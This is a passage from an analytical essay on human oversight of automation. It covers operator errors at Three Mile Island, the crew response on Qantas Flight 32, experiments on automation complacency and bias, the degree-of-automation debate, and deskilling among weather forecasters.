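The operators made their most damaging mistake with the emergency cooling pumps. These started automatically two minutes into the accident and forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. About two and a half minutes later, Edward Frederick, the other operator, turned one pump off and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The Commission concluded that, if the operators had left the pumps alone, the reactor core would not have been damaged, even with the relief valve stuck open.

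Frederick was responding to the water level in the pressuriser, which was rising fast. Operators used that level to judge how much water the whole system contained. This works in normal operation because only the pressuriser contains steam, so if it has plenty of water in it, everything below it must be full.

The operators' training had strengthened this assumption. Drawing on the official inquiries, Devanney writes in *A Little Background* that instructors taught operators to expect pressure and pressuriser level to rise and fall together, and that the simulator always behaved that way. Instructors also drilled them never to let the pressuriser fill completely, a condition plant staff called "going solid", which would have made the pressure harder to control. The simulator stopped if a trainee let this happen. The operators had never practised a leak in which the level rose while the pressure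 fell.

In this accident, the water level in the pressuriser rose for several reasons in turn. After 48 seconds, it rose because the operators had started a pump that added water faster than it leaked out. Soon afterwards the steam generators boiled dry, so the coolant heated up and expanded. After about five and a half minutes, the pressure had fallen so low that the coolant began to boil inside the reactor. Steam takes up far more room than the water it came from, so the bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressuriser. From then on, a rising level was a sign that the reactor was losing the water that covered its fuel.

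The gauge was accurate for the pressuriser, but the operators' mental model led them to misjudge the state of the reactor, and they kept draining water from a system that was already short of it. Other readings over the next hour or so could have corrected this mistake, but the operators either interpreted each one to fit what they already believed or could not explain it.

| Sign | What it meant | What the operators made of it |
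|---|---|---|
| The relief-valve light went out | Power to the valve was off | The valve had shut |
| The pressuriser level rose while pressure fell | The system was leaking, and later boiling | There was too much water |
| The drain pipe below the relief valve was hot, with a recorded peak of 285°F | The valve was still open | The pipe was slow to cool, and it usually ran hot anyway |
| A high-water alarm sounded for the sump in the reactor building at 4:11 | There was a leak | The water came from somewhere unknown |
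| The neutron count in the core rose at 4:20 | Steam was displacing water from around the fuel | They did not recognise its significance |
| The main coolant pumps shook violently soon after 5:00 | They were pumping steam as well as water | The shaking might damage the pumps, so they switched them off |

### Readings the operators had already seen

The operators noticed most of these readings, which suggests that the flood of alarms had not hidden the contradiction. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, knew that the drain pipe was hot and remembered a temperature of about 230°F. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, and another called for closing a backup valve, the block valve, at 130°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe often ran close to 200°F, and Zewe attributed the rest to heat left over from when the relief valve had opened.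 Because nobody had repaired the earlier leak, the staff had learned to disregard the reading that would have revealed the open valve.

A colleague telephoned Frederick to tell him that an instrument showed more than six feet of water in the sump. He checked the control-room computer, which showed the same level. He then recommended switching off the sump pumps because he did not want to pump water of unknown origin, which might be radioactive, out of the building. In terms of situation awareness, he had perceived the water level but had not understood what it meant.

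George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, reached the plant at about 4:45 and immediately noticed that the pressuriser level was very high while the pressure was low. He had never seen the two together. This was the central contradiction of the accident, but he did not trace it to the stuck valve because he had no explanation for both readings, and removing ninety of the hundred alarms would not have given him one.

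The volume of data more plausibly explains a smaller mistake. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps for the steam generators were running. He missed two lights showing that valves were closed on both of the pumps' supply lines, which stopped any water from getting through. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Faust found the closed valves after eight minutes. The delay made no significant difference to the outcome, but it distracted the operators when they most needed to work out what else was wrong.

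It was also easy to miss that the coolant was boiling. The panel displayed its pressure and temperature, but, as the Commission pointed out, nothing showed directly that this combination meant the water was turning to steam. An operator had to know the boiling point at that pressure and compare the temperature with it. Constant alarms make this sort of cross-checking less likely, although an operator who was sure that the system was full of water had little reason to try it even without alarms.

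The operators finally closed the block valve at 6:22, and witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was. Leland Rogers, who worked for the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had asked on a telephone call shortly after six whether the valve was shut. Frederick testified that a supervisor coming on for the next shift had suggested closing it, but also that he and his colleagues closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. Two of these three accounts credit someone who had not spent the previous two hours among the alarms. Having less data may have helped that person, but so may having no earlier diagnosis to give up. Closing the valve did not restore the operators' understanding, and almost another hour passed before anyone turned the emergency cooling pumps back up.

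### Qantas Flight 32

The pilots of Qantas Flight 32 handled a sudden flood of warnings well. On 4 November 2010, their Airbus A380 was climbing through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore when one of its engines burst, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA* (2013). An oil pipe with too thin a wall had cracked, the escaping oil had caught fire, and a turbine disc had broken away from its shaft and flown apart. The plane carried 469 people, according to the Centre for Aviation's *ATSB*, a summary of the official account.

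Fragments of the disc cut into the wing and the underside of the aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the fragments damaged about 650 wires, and that most of the affected systems had damaged wiring but were not hit themselves. The pilots heard two loud bangs, then saw warning messages fill the electronic centralised aircraft monitor, a display that lists faults and how the crew should respond. The bureau's timeline of how the crew worked through these messages is part of an 18-page appendix. The report also covers warnings during the final approach and the crew's inability to shut down an engine, so the trouble lasted through the flight.

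The ATSB says the crew completed the required actions for a "multitude of system failures" and returned safely to Singapore. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response* (2010) describes the approach recorded in the bureau's preliminary report as thorough and systematic. By his own account, the captain also asked what still worked rather than what had failed.

That question makes the amount of data manageable. A badly damaged aircraft may have a very long list of faults, but it needs fairly few things to land: enough thrust, enough control, enough fuel, wheels and brakes. A pilot who starts from this short list has a structure for organizing each new message. Woods and colleagues argued that people need some structure of this kind before they can pick out what matters. However, this is a captain's own description of a success, so it doesn't establish that the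 crew would have done worse without the question.

There were also more people than usual to do the work. *Qantas Flight 32* (Sullivan, 2010) lists five pilots: the captain, a first officer, a second officer, a second captain training to assess other pilots, and a supervising captain who was training him. While one person flew, others could deal with the messages and check each other's reasoning. Milford Haven had two operators for its 275 alarms. Having five highly qualified pilots is an obvious rival explanation for the good result, though nobody can test it by rerunning the flight with two. But extra people don't automatically help, and in the Army experiment described earlier, sharing all the information between partners brought no measurable gain in speed.

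A more important difference from Three Mile Island is that the pilots' first belief about the cause was correct. The bangs and first indications pointed to a failure of the No. 2 engine, which had failed, so the pilots did not have to find the one false reading among hundreds of true ones and change their minds. Flight 32 shows that a crew with a sound idea of what has happened can cope with a large volume of warnings. It does not show how the same crew would have fared if an indicator had misled them about the initial failure, as one did at Three Mile Island.

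### Did the flood hide the truth?

Both industrial accidents only partly fit the explanation that a false indication first misled operators and the volume of data then hid the contradictory readings that would have exposed it.

The false indication at Milford Haven is well established, and the operators there had no direct reason to think that valve B was shut. At Three Mile Island, the misleading light explains why the leak lasted so long, but the core would have survived the leak. The operators' decision to cut the emergency cooling destroyed it. They based that decision on a level gauge that was working properly, but which they misread because of what they had learned.

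The claim about volume is weaker. At Milford Haven, no screen showed the flows together, so the contradiction was missing from the display even before the alarm flood. At Three Mile Island, several people saw contradictory readings and could not make sense of them. The alarms probably did real harm in both places by taking up time and attention that the operators could have spent on cross-checking. But there is no good evidence that fewer alarms alone would have enabled either crew to work out what was wrong.

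The Commission put training first among the causes of the operators' confusion and called it "greatly deficient". It next blamed the written procedures, which an operator could read as telling him to do the wrong thing, and the failure to pass on lessons from earlier incidents. It cited the control room, with its hundreds of alarms, as a further example of how little attention the industry had paid to human beings. But it thought a few fairly cheap improvements to the control room would have made the accident significantly easier to manage. It suggested that the design was poor because engineers had concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system, which leave operators no time to act. Operators have hours to respond to a small leak, so the outcome depends on what they understand.

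Other causes of poor oversight explain these events less well. The operators at Three Mile Island intervened within minutes, overriding an automatic system that had been doing the right thing, so they were not passive watchers who took over too late. They and their colleagues said they had never met this combination of events at the plant or in the simulator, so they had never had the chance to learn the skill, let alone lose it through lack of practice.

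An incident eighteen months earlier supports the emphasis on training. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators also interfered with the emergency cooling, apparently because they too relied on the level. Something the two crews had in common, such as their industry training, explains the shared mistake better than the alarms at one plant do. However, Davis-Besse may also have had an alarm flood, which would weaken the comparison.

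### Accidents are a biased sample

Davis-Besse suffered no serious damage. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the operators closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. Few people outside the industry have heard of the incident, which illustrates a problem with all evidence of this kind, since investigators choose cases by how they ended.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that industrial plants have 1,000 serious upsets in a year, that each sets off an alarm flood, and that two end in explosions. Both accident reports will describe an alarm flood. The floods caused both explosions if operators would have recovered from all 1,000 upsets without them, but neither if those two upsets would have ended in explosions even in quiet control rooms. The reports could look much the same in either case, because they can't show how operators would have done without a flood.

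Flight 32 has the opposite bias. It became famous because the crew coped with extraordinary damage, so it makes pilots look better at handling floods of warnings than a random sample of emergencies might.

Uneventful cases can be just as informative if someone studies them. After Davis-Besse, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer noted that the operators had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling, and he urged the company to give operators clear instructions. A company memorandum warned that the same events in a reactor at full power would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core. When the accident at Three Mile Island happened thirteen months after the engineer wrote, the reactor was running at 97 per cent of full power and its operators had received no new instructions.

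## Why do skilled people start following the machine?

The operators at Three Mile Island overrode an automatic system that was doing the right thing. Skilled people also make the opposite mistake and go along with a machine that is wrong. One explanation is that an operator has too much to do, and the machine gives her a summary or a recommendation. Checking it takes time, and it is nearly always right, so she checks less and less, until she is approving judgements she used to make herself. Experiments support some steps of this explanation better than others, and the step from large amounts of data to reliance has the least support.

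### What a check costs

Suppose the chemical plant installs a program that reads twelve instruments around the 1,000-litre tank and recommends a setting for the inlet valve. The operator can accept the recommendation in a few seconds. To check it, she has to read the twelve instruments herself, which takes two minutes at ten seconds each. If the program is wrong once in every 200 recommendations and she checks them all, she spends 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours, for each error she finds. (All these numbers are invented.)

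Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the consequences of an error. If a wrong setting means twenty minutes of extra work later in the shift, she would do better to accept every recommendation and fix the occasional mistake. If it could burst the tank, checking is worth the six hours and forty minutes, and accepting recommendations unchecked would be complacent.

An operator's own experience is a poor guide to the risk. Someone who checks 100 of these recommendations has a 61 per cent chance of finding no errors. Most operators could therefore check carefully for weeks and conclude that checking was a waste of time.

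Accepting a recommendation also takes less thought than setting the valve by hand, which requires the operator to predict where the level should be. A prediction like that exposed the missing fifty litres. When she is only approving a setting, she just has to judge whether it looks reasonable, and slightly wrong settings usually look reasonable.

### Monitoring alongside other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people stop noticing a machine's mistakes. Forty people took part in four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions,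 either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

After about twenty minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether the reliability was constant or variable.

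The participants could evidently spot the failures, but did so less often when they also had to handle tracking and fuel. This supports the idea that people check less when checking competes with other work. The experiment compared machines whose performance was steady with machines whose performance varied, so it doesn't show that people become complacent only about very good machines. People may just have more reason to keep checking a machine when its performance keeps changing.

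Research on driving supports this. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers who took up other tasks had poorer situation awareness with adaptive cruise control or highly automated driving than when driving manually. It also notes that drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to attend to the road, while drivers of highly automated cars are free to do something else.

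However, handing over one task can also improve a person's grasp of the rest. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes a simulated military mission in which one person supervised an uncrewed aircraft and a ground vehicle. Participants had to identify targets, restart or reroute the ground vehicle when it stopped, answer radio messages, and notice when a symbol moved on a map. When a program identified the targets for them, they noticed more of these movements, had better situation awareness and reported less workload. They noticed still more movements and reported even less workload when the program switched on only if they had begun to miss movements.

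These results are compatible with the 1993 experiment, which tested whether people noticed faults in the task they had handed over. In the later study, people answered questions about the mission as a whole, and those who no longer had to identify targets could give more attention to everything else. An overseer may therefore get a better general picture from automation and still be slow to notice the automation's mistakes.

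Expertise does not stop people from following the machine. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also found automation bias in both groups, and in teams as well as individuals. It concluded that training and instructions could not prevent this bias.

### Taking over when the machine fails

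An operator who has been approving recommendations may suddenly have to work without them. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to recommend decisions. They varied how much control people kept while using the system, then made it fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness, and the results supported using intermediate levels of automation.

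Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. In the tank example, an operator who only approves settings may see the inflow and outflow without relating them. If the program then fails, she lacks what Bainbridge called "working storage".

If this explanation is right, understanding should suffer more than perception. In slides on aircraft automation, Endsley draws a related distinction between detecting that a system has failed and working out what state it is in. A loud alarm could ensure that the operator notices a failure without helping them decide what to do next.

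The experiment is good evidence that the degree of control matters, but weaker evidence about why. Someone who gives up control may also get different feedback from the system and pay less attention to it. Endsley and Kiris recognised both as possible causes of slow takeovers, and it is hard to change the level of control without also affecting feedback and attention.

### Thirty pilots and a suggested route

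A machine's recommendation may also influence which options people think of. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied this with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot thought aloud while deciding how to route an aircraft around bad weather in four cases.

The researchers assigned ten pilots at random to each of three versions of a planning program. The first group drew routes on a map, and the program calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The second group could also set limits, such as no turbulence, and ask for the shortest route that met them. The third group had both tools, and the program also showed them a suggested route at the start of each case. All three versions gave access to the same weather data.

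In the first case, a line of thunderstorms lay across the route, and all 30 pilots chose to fly north of it. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it proposed, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose that path, and six flew further north.

Layton and colleagues trace this difference to how the pilots worked. Pilots who drew a route had to choose each stretch in turn. When deciding whether to turn towards their destination, they zoomed in on the map and saw that turning there would take them close to the storm's forecast position. This prompted some to wonder aloud what would happen if the storm moved further than forecast. Most of the other pilots looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country, saw that it cleared the storm and accepted it. All the routes were reasonable, but the pilots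 who drew their own were more likely to allow for the forecast being wrong.

In the second case, the computer helped. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south around a storm, where headwinds added about 3 per cent to their fuel use and eight minutes to their flight. Three pilots in this group had not looked at the wind map. All ten pilots who received an automatic suggestion took the better route, to the north, as did nine of the ten who could ask for one.

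The researchers designed the third case so that the computer would give bad advice. The program treated weather forecasts as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that might grow and merge. When the program suggested this route automatically, four of ten pilots chose it, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a route and one of the ten who drew their own.

Layton and colleagues emphasize the 40 per cent who accepted the poor plan, but they do not report a significance test for these counts. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as four against one about 30 per cent of the time. The first case is better evidence that the program's design changed the pilots' choices, because the difference there was far too large to attribute to chance.

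It would be natural to assume that the pilots who followed the bad advice had not looked at anything else. But the number of pilots in each group of ten who worked out routes in more than one general direction, such as both north and south of a storm, tells a different story:

| Case | Drew their own routes | Could ask for a route | Received an automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
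| 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

An early suggestion did not always narrow the pilots' search. The pilots who received suggestions explored less than those who drew their own routes in the first two cases, but more in the third and fourth, although the difference in the fourth was not significant. In the third case, several of these pilots worked out a western alternative but rejected it solely because it ran into moderate turbulence near the end. They then went back to the computer's eastern route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

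These pilots put time into an alternative, found a fault with it, and fell back on the route already on the screen, so they were not accepting the recommendation to save themselves work. They came to follow the machine in a different way from operators whose checking gradually declines. Telling operators to consider alternatives would not prevent this, because these pilots did consider one but compared it with the suggestion on only one point.

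Pilots working without a suggestion made similar mistakes. The one pilot who drew the eastern route himself chose each waypoint separately and did not compare the whole route with a western one. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Another pilot in his group flew all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24 per cent more fuel than on the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore reject the simple rule that designers should limit automation to keep people involved. They also consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, because it leaves out which features of a display led a pilot to overlook what.

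This study gives some support to the claim that automation makes skilled people less adaptable. Pilots who received suggestions reasoned less about what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and they need that reasoning to adapt to changing weather. However, the evidence comes partly from what they said aloud, and a pilot can consider a possibility without mentioning it. The study also lasted only three hours, about half of it training, so it shows that a display can discourage people from using a skill they still have, not that they lose the skill over years. Experience did not seem to protect the pilots, since the researchers found no apparent relationship between their performance and how much or what kind of flying they had done.

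### Do the gains and losses rise together?

If people rely more on machines that do more, a higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve performance while the machine works and worsen it when the machine fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Several of them had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

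For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the systems from least to most automated and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation that is +1 if a measure rises at every step up in automation, −1 if it falls at every step, and near zero if it has no consistent direction. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, and −0.29 for situation awareness. Workload also tended to fall as automation increased, but less consistently than routine performance rose.

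These figures measure how consistently performance changed, but not by how much. A tau of −0.34 could reflect losses of half a second or half an hour. A designer would need to know the size of the loss and how often the machine fails before deciding whether the routine gains were worth it.

The losses seemed most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. In the tank example, the program would go from reporting fifty missing litres to recommending that the operator close the inlet. This suggests that recommendations carry more risk than summaries of the data, although a summary can still be wrong or incomplete.

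Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern in more realistic work. Licensed crews carried out procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness improved as the degree of automation rose, the opposite of the lumberjack effect. The expected changes in workload and performance during failures did not appear.

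Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their strongest objection is that a valve in the simulated plant failed to close while the procedure system kept working, whereas the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself stops or gives wrong advice. A system designed to help operators manage faults could easily improve their handling of a stuck valve and still leave them helpless if it recommended the wrong step.

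This seems right as a defence of the model. But operators have to deal with broken equipment as well as broken automation, and at Three Mile Island the original fault was a valve that stuck open. If more automation does no harm when equipment fails, that is a useful result, even though it doesn't test the lumberjack effect.

Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. Operators might be able to answer such questions from general knowledge of the plant. For example, they can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. It is therefore hard to treat the improvement as evidence that operators knew more about the plant's current state. Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated criticism of the measure and defended it in their article.

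The experiment had only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect worse performance during failures, though the researchers did find a difference in situation awareness. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it could not compare gains in normal work with losses during a failure. The operators' own ratings of being out of the loop followed the pattern that the lumberjack effect predicts, and Wickens and colleagues complain that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight.

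Jamieson and Skraaning had other reasons for doubt. Their earlier presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), singled out four studies from the meta-analysis that used professional or military participants, or especially realistic simulations. Two of these measured performance after a failure and three measured situation awareness, and none showed a loss on either measure. Their table lists the fourth, a study of airline pilots, only as showing a gain in routine performance, though the meta-analysis had cited it as an example of the trade-off.

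Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed older nuclear simulator studies. In a 2002 study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance during failures. Most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone, and did not have to use the automated procedures, so this is weak evidence about real crews. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. The researchers searched the records for moments when an operator had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable ones. After experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected losses in performance had not occurred.

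Jamieson and Skraaning's most basic objection is that degree of automation may not be a meaningful quantity in real work. They tried to rank six realistic scenarios from a 1998 experiment by counting how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often people had to replace them. Different formulas gave different rankings, and almost any order was possible. A laboratory researcher can vary the amount of automated help while keeping the task the same, but in a power plant the devices and the work people do alongside them change together, so it is hard to tell how much of any effect comes from the automation. They have said they would rather build up knowledge from prototypes and experiments in complex work than rely on models whose predictions they doubt.

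In *Impact of Automation*, another study of a complex control setting, Balfe et al. found benefits but no simple trade-off. People experienced less workload as the level of automation rose, during both disruptions and normal running, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. The result shows that automation can still help in abnormal conditions, provided that it keeps working.

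Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis included few studies of real operators in realistic settings, and they say it is an open question whether their model applies to such work. Some later writers have been less cautious. Johnson (2025), for example, cites the meta-analysis as showing clear trade-offs without mentioning the dispute. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that, in fairly simple tasks, people who have been relying on more automation tend to do worse when it fails. Nobody in this exchange has shown how large that effect is for a trained crew in a working plant.

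### Does the volume of data itself cause reliance?

None of the experiments in this section varied the amount of data and measured how far people relied on the machine. Layton and colleagues come closest, because they gave all their pilots a large set of weather displays and saw that some had trouble keeping track of them. One pilot planned the early part of a flight from the forecast weather when he should have used the current weather, and others never opened the wind display. Layton and colleagues warn that giving planners more data will not necessarily help them, and expect such problems to grow as more displays are added.

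But the pilots in these examples were drawing their own routes, with no suggestion on the screen to follow, and their trouble with the data led them to make worse plans. The study can't show whether pilots with more data would have accepted more suggestions, because every version of the program gave access to the same displays.

The case for a link between data and reliance therefore rests on an inference. If the tank program drew on 24 instruments instead of 12, a full check would take four minutes instead of two, and finding one error would take more than thirteen hours. Parasuraman and colleagues showed in 1993 that people miss more of a machine's failures when they have other work to do. So an operator with more readings to check and no more time would probably check less and accept more of the machine's mistakes.

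Each part of this is plausible, but the 1993 experiment added tasks rather than readings. Steering an aircraft and managing fuel demand continual attention, while people may ignore a long list of readings until they want it. The drivers who lost awareness had also taken up other tasks. Surplus data may or may not compete for attention in the same way as these tasks.

The Army experiment with wrongly labelled sources gives a further hint, since its players seem to have followed the bad labels while under pressure. But that comparison changed the labels, not the number of reports, so it doesn't show whether players with fewer reports would have trusted the labels less.

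More data could also make people rely on a machine less. At Three Mile Island, the flood of alarms gave Craig Faust a reason to disregard the alarm panel. An extra instrument can also make a machine's error easier to see. With a second level gauge on the tank, an operator could check a doubtful recommendation in ten seconds, when she might otherwise have had to work out the level from the flows. Additional data helps with checking if it shortens the time needed to find a reading that would expose a mistake, but it can also lengthen that time.

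An experiment could separate these possibilities. All operators would receive the same recommendations, including a few wrong ones, but some would have six readings to check them against and others would have 24. Half of each group would also have a second task. The researchers would count how often the operators opened the readings and how many wrong recommendations they accepted. If operators with 24 readings accepted more errors even without a second task, the volume of data would itself be a cause of reliance. If they did so only with a second task, the shortage of time would be the more important cause, and giving operators fewer other duties might help as much as removing readings from the screen.

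## Do experts lose skill over years of using such tools?

Bainbridge expected unused skills to fade over the years, but the route-planning experiment was too short to test this. A person who does badly without a machine may have lost the skill, may never have learned it, or may still have it but be out of the habit of using it. Only the first two count as deskilling, though a skill left unused for long enough may well fade.

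### Faded, never learned or unused

Suppose the controller on the 1,000-litre tank breaks down and three operators each try to fill the tank by hand. All three do badly. Anna filled tanks by hand for ten years before the controller arrived, but has since lost the skill. Ben joined afterwards and never learned it. Carla still has the skill, but she is used to leaving the flows to the controller and isn't watching them closely.

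The plant could tell them apart by switching the controller off on purpose, giving everyone a good reason to try, and repeating the test over several weeks, since one bad day isn't enough to go on.

| Operator | First test by hand | Later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, whose skill has faded | Worse than her old scores | She recovers faster than a beginner learns |
| Ben, who never learned | Poor, with no better scores in his past | He improves at a beginner's pace |
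| Carla, who stopped using her skill | About as good as her old scores | Little change |

The plant would need scores from before the controller arrived, or it could mistake Ben for Anna. It would also need a similar group of operators who kept filling tanks by hand, in case everyone's results had changed for some other reason. Ideally, it would assign the controller to operators at random. The best-known studies of forecasters, pilots and doctors each lack at least one of these.

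### Weather forecasters and "meteorological cancer"

American weather forecasters have worked with computer guidance since the late 1950s. Their history is hard to interpret because the amounts of data and automated advice grew together. Numerical weather prediction simulates the atmosphere on a computer, starting from recent observations. In the 1970s forecasters also began to receive model output statistics (MOS), which use past relationships between simulations and the weather that followed to turn a simulation into a local forecast, such as a 40 per cent chance of rain.

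Leonard Snellman, chief scientist of the US National Weather Service's Western Region, warned in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977) that "meteorological cancer" was spreading through forecast offices. He meant that a forecaster could come to work, accept the computer's forecast, put it into words and go home without using his knowledge of meteorology. Managers made this worse because they usually criticised a forecaster who departed from the guidance and was wrong, but seldom praised one who did so and was right.

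Snellman credited computers with a tremendous improvement in forecasts, but he objected to a plan, popular with some managers, to limit forecasters to the first few hours of each forecast and leave the rest to the computer. He wrote that expecting people to accept the computer's guidance until a critical situation arose was like asking an athlete to perform in pressure games without ever practising.

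Snellman had only thin evidence that forecasts had got worse. Forecasts for Chicago had declined slightly over six years and then recovered over two. He thought the decline might be a sign of the cancer, but admitted he needed more information. He joked that an earlier improvement in Chicago could equally be credited to his leaving the office in 1951.

A programme in his own region produced more useful evidence. From December 1975, the region compared each office's rain forecasts with the computer's and sent out a weekly ranking. The region used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. If it rains, a forecaster who gave a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 for that day, while one who passed on a computer forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25.

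That winter, the region's forecasters issued their best rain probabilities ever, and they beat the computer by a record margin for the later parts of the forecast. They probably couldn't have done this within a few months if they had forgotten how to forecast. Like Carla, they seem to have kept the skill and needed only a reason to use it. This was only one winter, and the region had no comparison group, but comparing the forecasters with the computer at least accounts for some of the effect of an easy season.

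Snellman also worried about newcomers. He quoted a letter from J. S. Sawyer, a retired British meteorologist, who regretted that forecasters no longer met every day to discuss the weather map. Sawyer wondered whether younger colleagues were acquiring the insight into the atmosphere that his generation had gained from those discussions. If they weren't, they would be in Ben's position, but neither Snellman nor Sawyer had measurements to show this.

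Cooley, Zbar and colleagues found in *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary April 1973 to March 1978* that local offices across the country still beat the central computer guidance on temperature and rain, but generally by a shrinking margin. Both sets of forecasts were improving, so the narrowing margin could reflect better guidance rather than a loss of human skill.

Snellman worried about finished forecasts that people could pass on without thinking, not about the amount of data. He wanted forecasters to have more data, including animated charts, local models and quick access to similar weather patterns from the past. San Francisco finished top of the regional ranking, and he gave part of the credit to the satellite film loops that its forecasters always had to hand.

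### Two weeks without the models

In 1982, a group of Canadian forecasters at the Pacific Weather Centre tested the effect of computer guidance by working without most of it, including numerical models, for two weeks. In *Experiment in forecasting without numerical models*, Baerg, Neil and Lauze explain that meteorologists feared the growing amount of guidance, some of it of questionable quality, was harming forecasters.

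*Project Phoenix* (McCarthy, Purcell and Ball, 2007) describes a later trial in Winnipeg, in which three forecasters prepared public forecasts for Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba for two weeks in early 2001. They started from a computer-written text forecast, then worked only from observations such as radar, satellite pictures and balloon soundings. They could see no other model output. *Prévision au Canada. Les méthodes traditionnelles supérieures aux modèles* (2002), in the French magazine Met-Mar, describes their methods as unused since the 1970s.

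Their forecasts were significantly better than both the automated text and the official forecasts, whose writers had all the usual guidance. The office repeated the trial a few months later with the same result, then turned it into a training course. More than a dozen further groups, including one of senior staff and one of recent graduates, took a one-week version. Every group greatly improved on the automated forecasts and did at least slightly better than the official ones.

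If the forecasters' skills had seriously faded, recovering them would probably have taken more than a week or two. The graduates' success also suggests that newcomers had learned more than Sawyer feared, although the course may have taught them some of it. But McCarthy and colleagues ran the project, and their summary gives no figures. A small team that knows someone is scoring it may also try harder than colleagues on an ordinary shift.

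Project Phoenix also changed two things at once, giving its forecasters much less to read and less advice to follow. They may have done better because they had time to study the observations, or because they had to reach their own conclusions. To separate these explanations, the office could have given one team the usual number of charts, all from observations, and another team a few charts from a single model.

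The official forecasts also improved considerably after the project. Purcell, one of its organisers, credits both the revival of the old techniques and what forecasters learned from the detailed scoring that began at the same time. Snellman's region had also improved after it started scoring its forecasts.

### How expert forecasters work

Pliske, Crandall and Klein (2004) described a group of highly skilled forecasters, whom they called "intuitive-based scientists". They build their own picture of the atmosphere from observations before they look at the computer's forecast. They think in images, recognise patterns quickly, and keep revising their mental models of weather systems as new data arrive. Less skilled forecasters are more likely to start from the computer's forecast or follow a fixed procedure.

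LaDue (2013) notes that how forecasters sought and made sense of information seems to have best distinguished skill levels in Pliske's work. *Expertise in Weather Forecasting*, a 2019 handbook chapter, likewise contrasts novices, who apply rules, with experts, who use their knowledge flexibly.

A forecaster who forms her own picture first can compare it with the computer's answer, like the tank operator who had predicted the level.

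According to McCarthy's review, the central warning of the book *Minding the Weather* (Hoffman, LaDue and colleagues, 2017) is that forecasters who rely on models and rules of thumb stunt their own professional growth. Experience makes them proficient, but it isn't enough to make them experts, who also carry a large mental library of past cases, including their failures. McCarthy is not a neutral reviewer, because he co-founded Project Phoenix, which the book discusses.

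In *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*, Stuart, Market and colleagues reported much the same view from a 2004 forum of forecasters and managers. They added that forecasters had more data and guidance than ever but could spend more of a shift producing graphics and text than working out what the weather was doing.

None of this proves that relying on guidance stops people from becoming experts. People with a gift for the work may prefer to assess the situation themselves, while weaker colleagues sensibly rely on the computer. A test would have to train separate groups of similar recruits in each approach and follow them for years.

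### When the computer is the better forecaster

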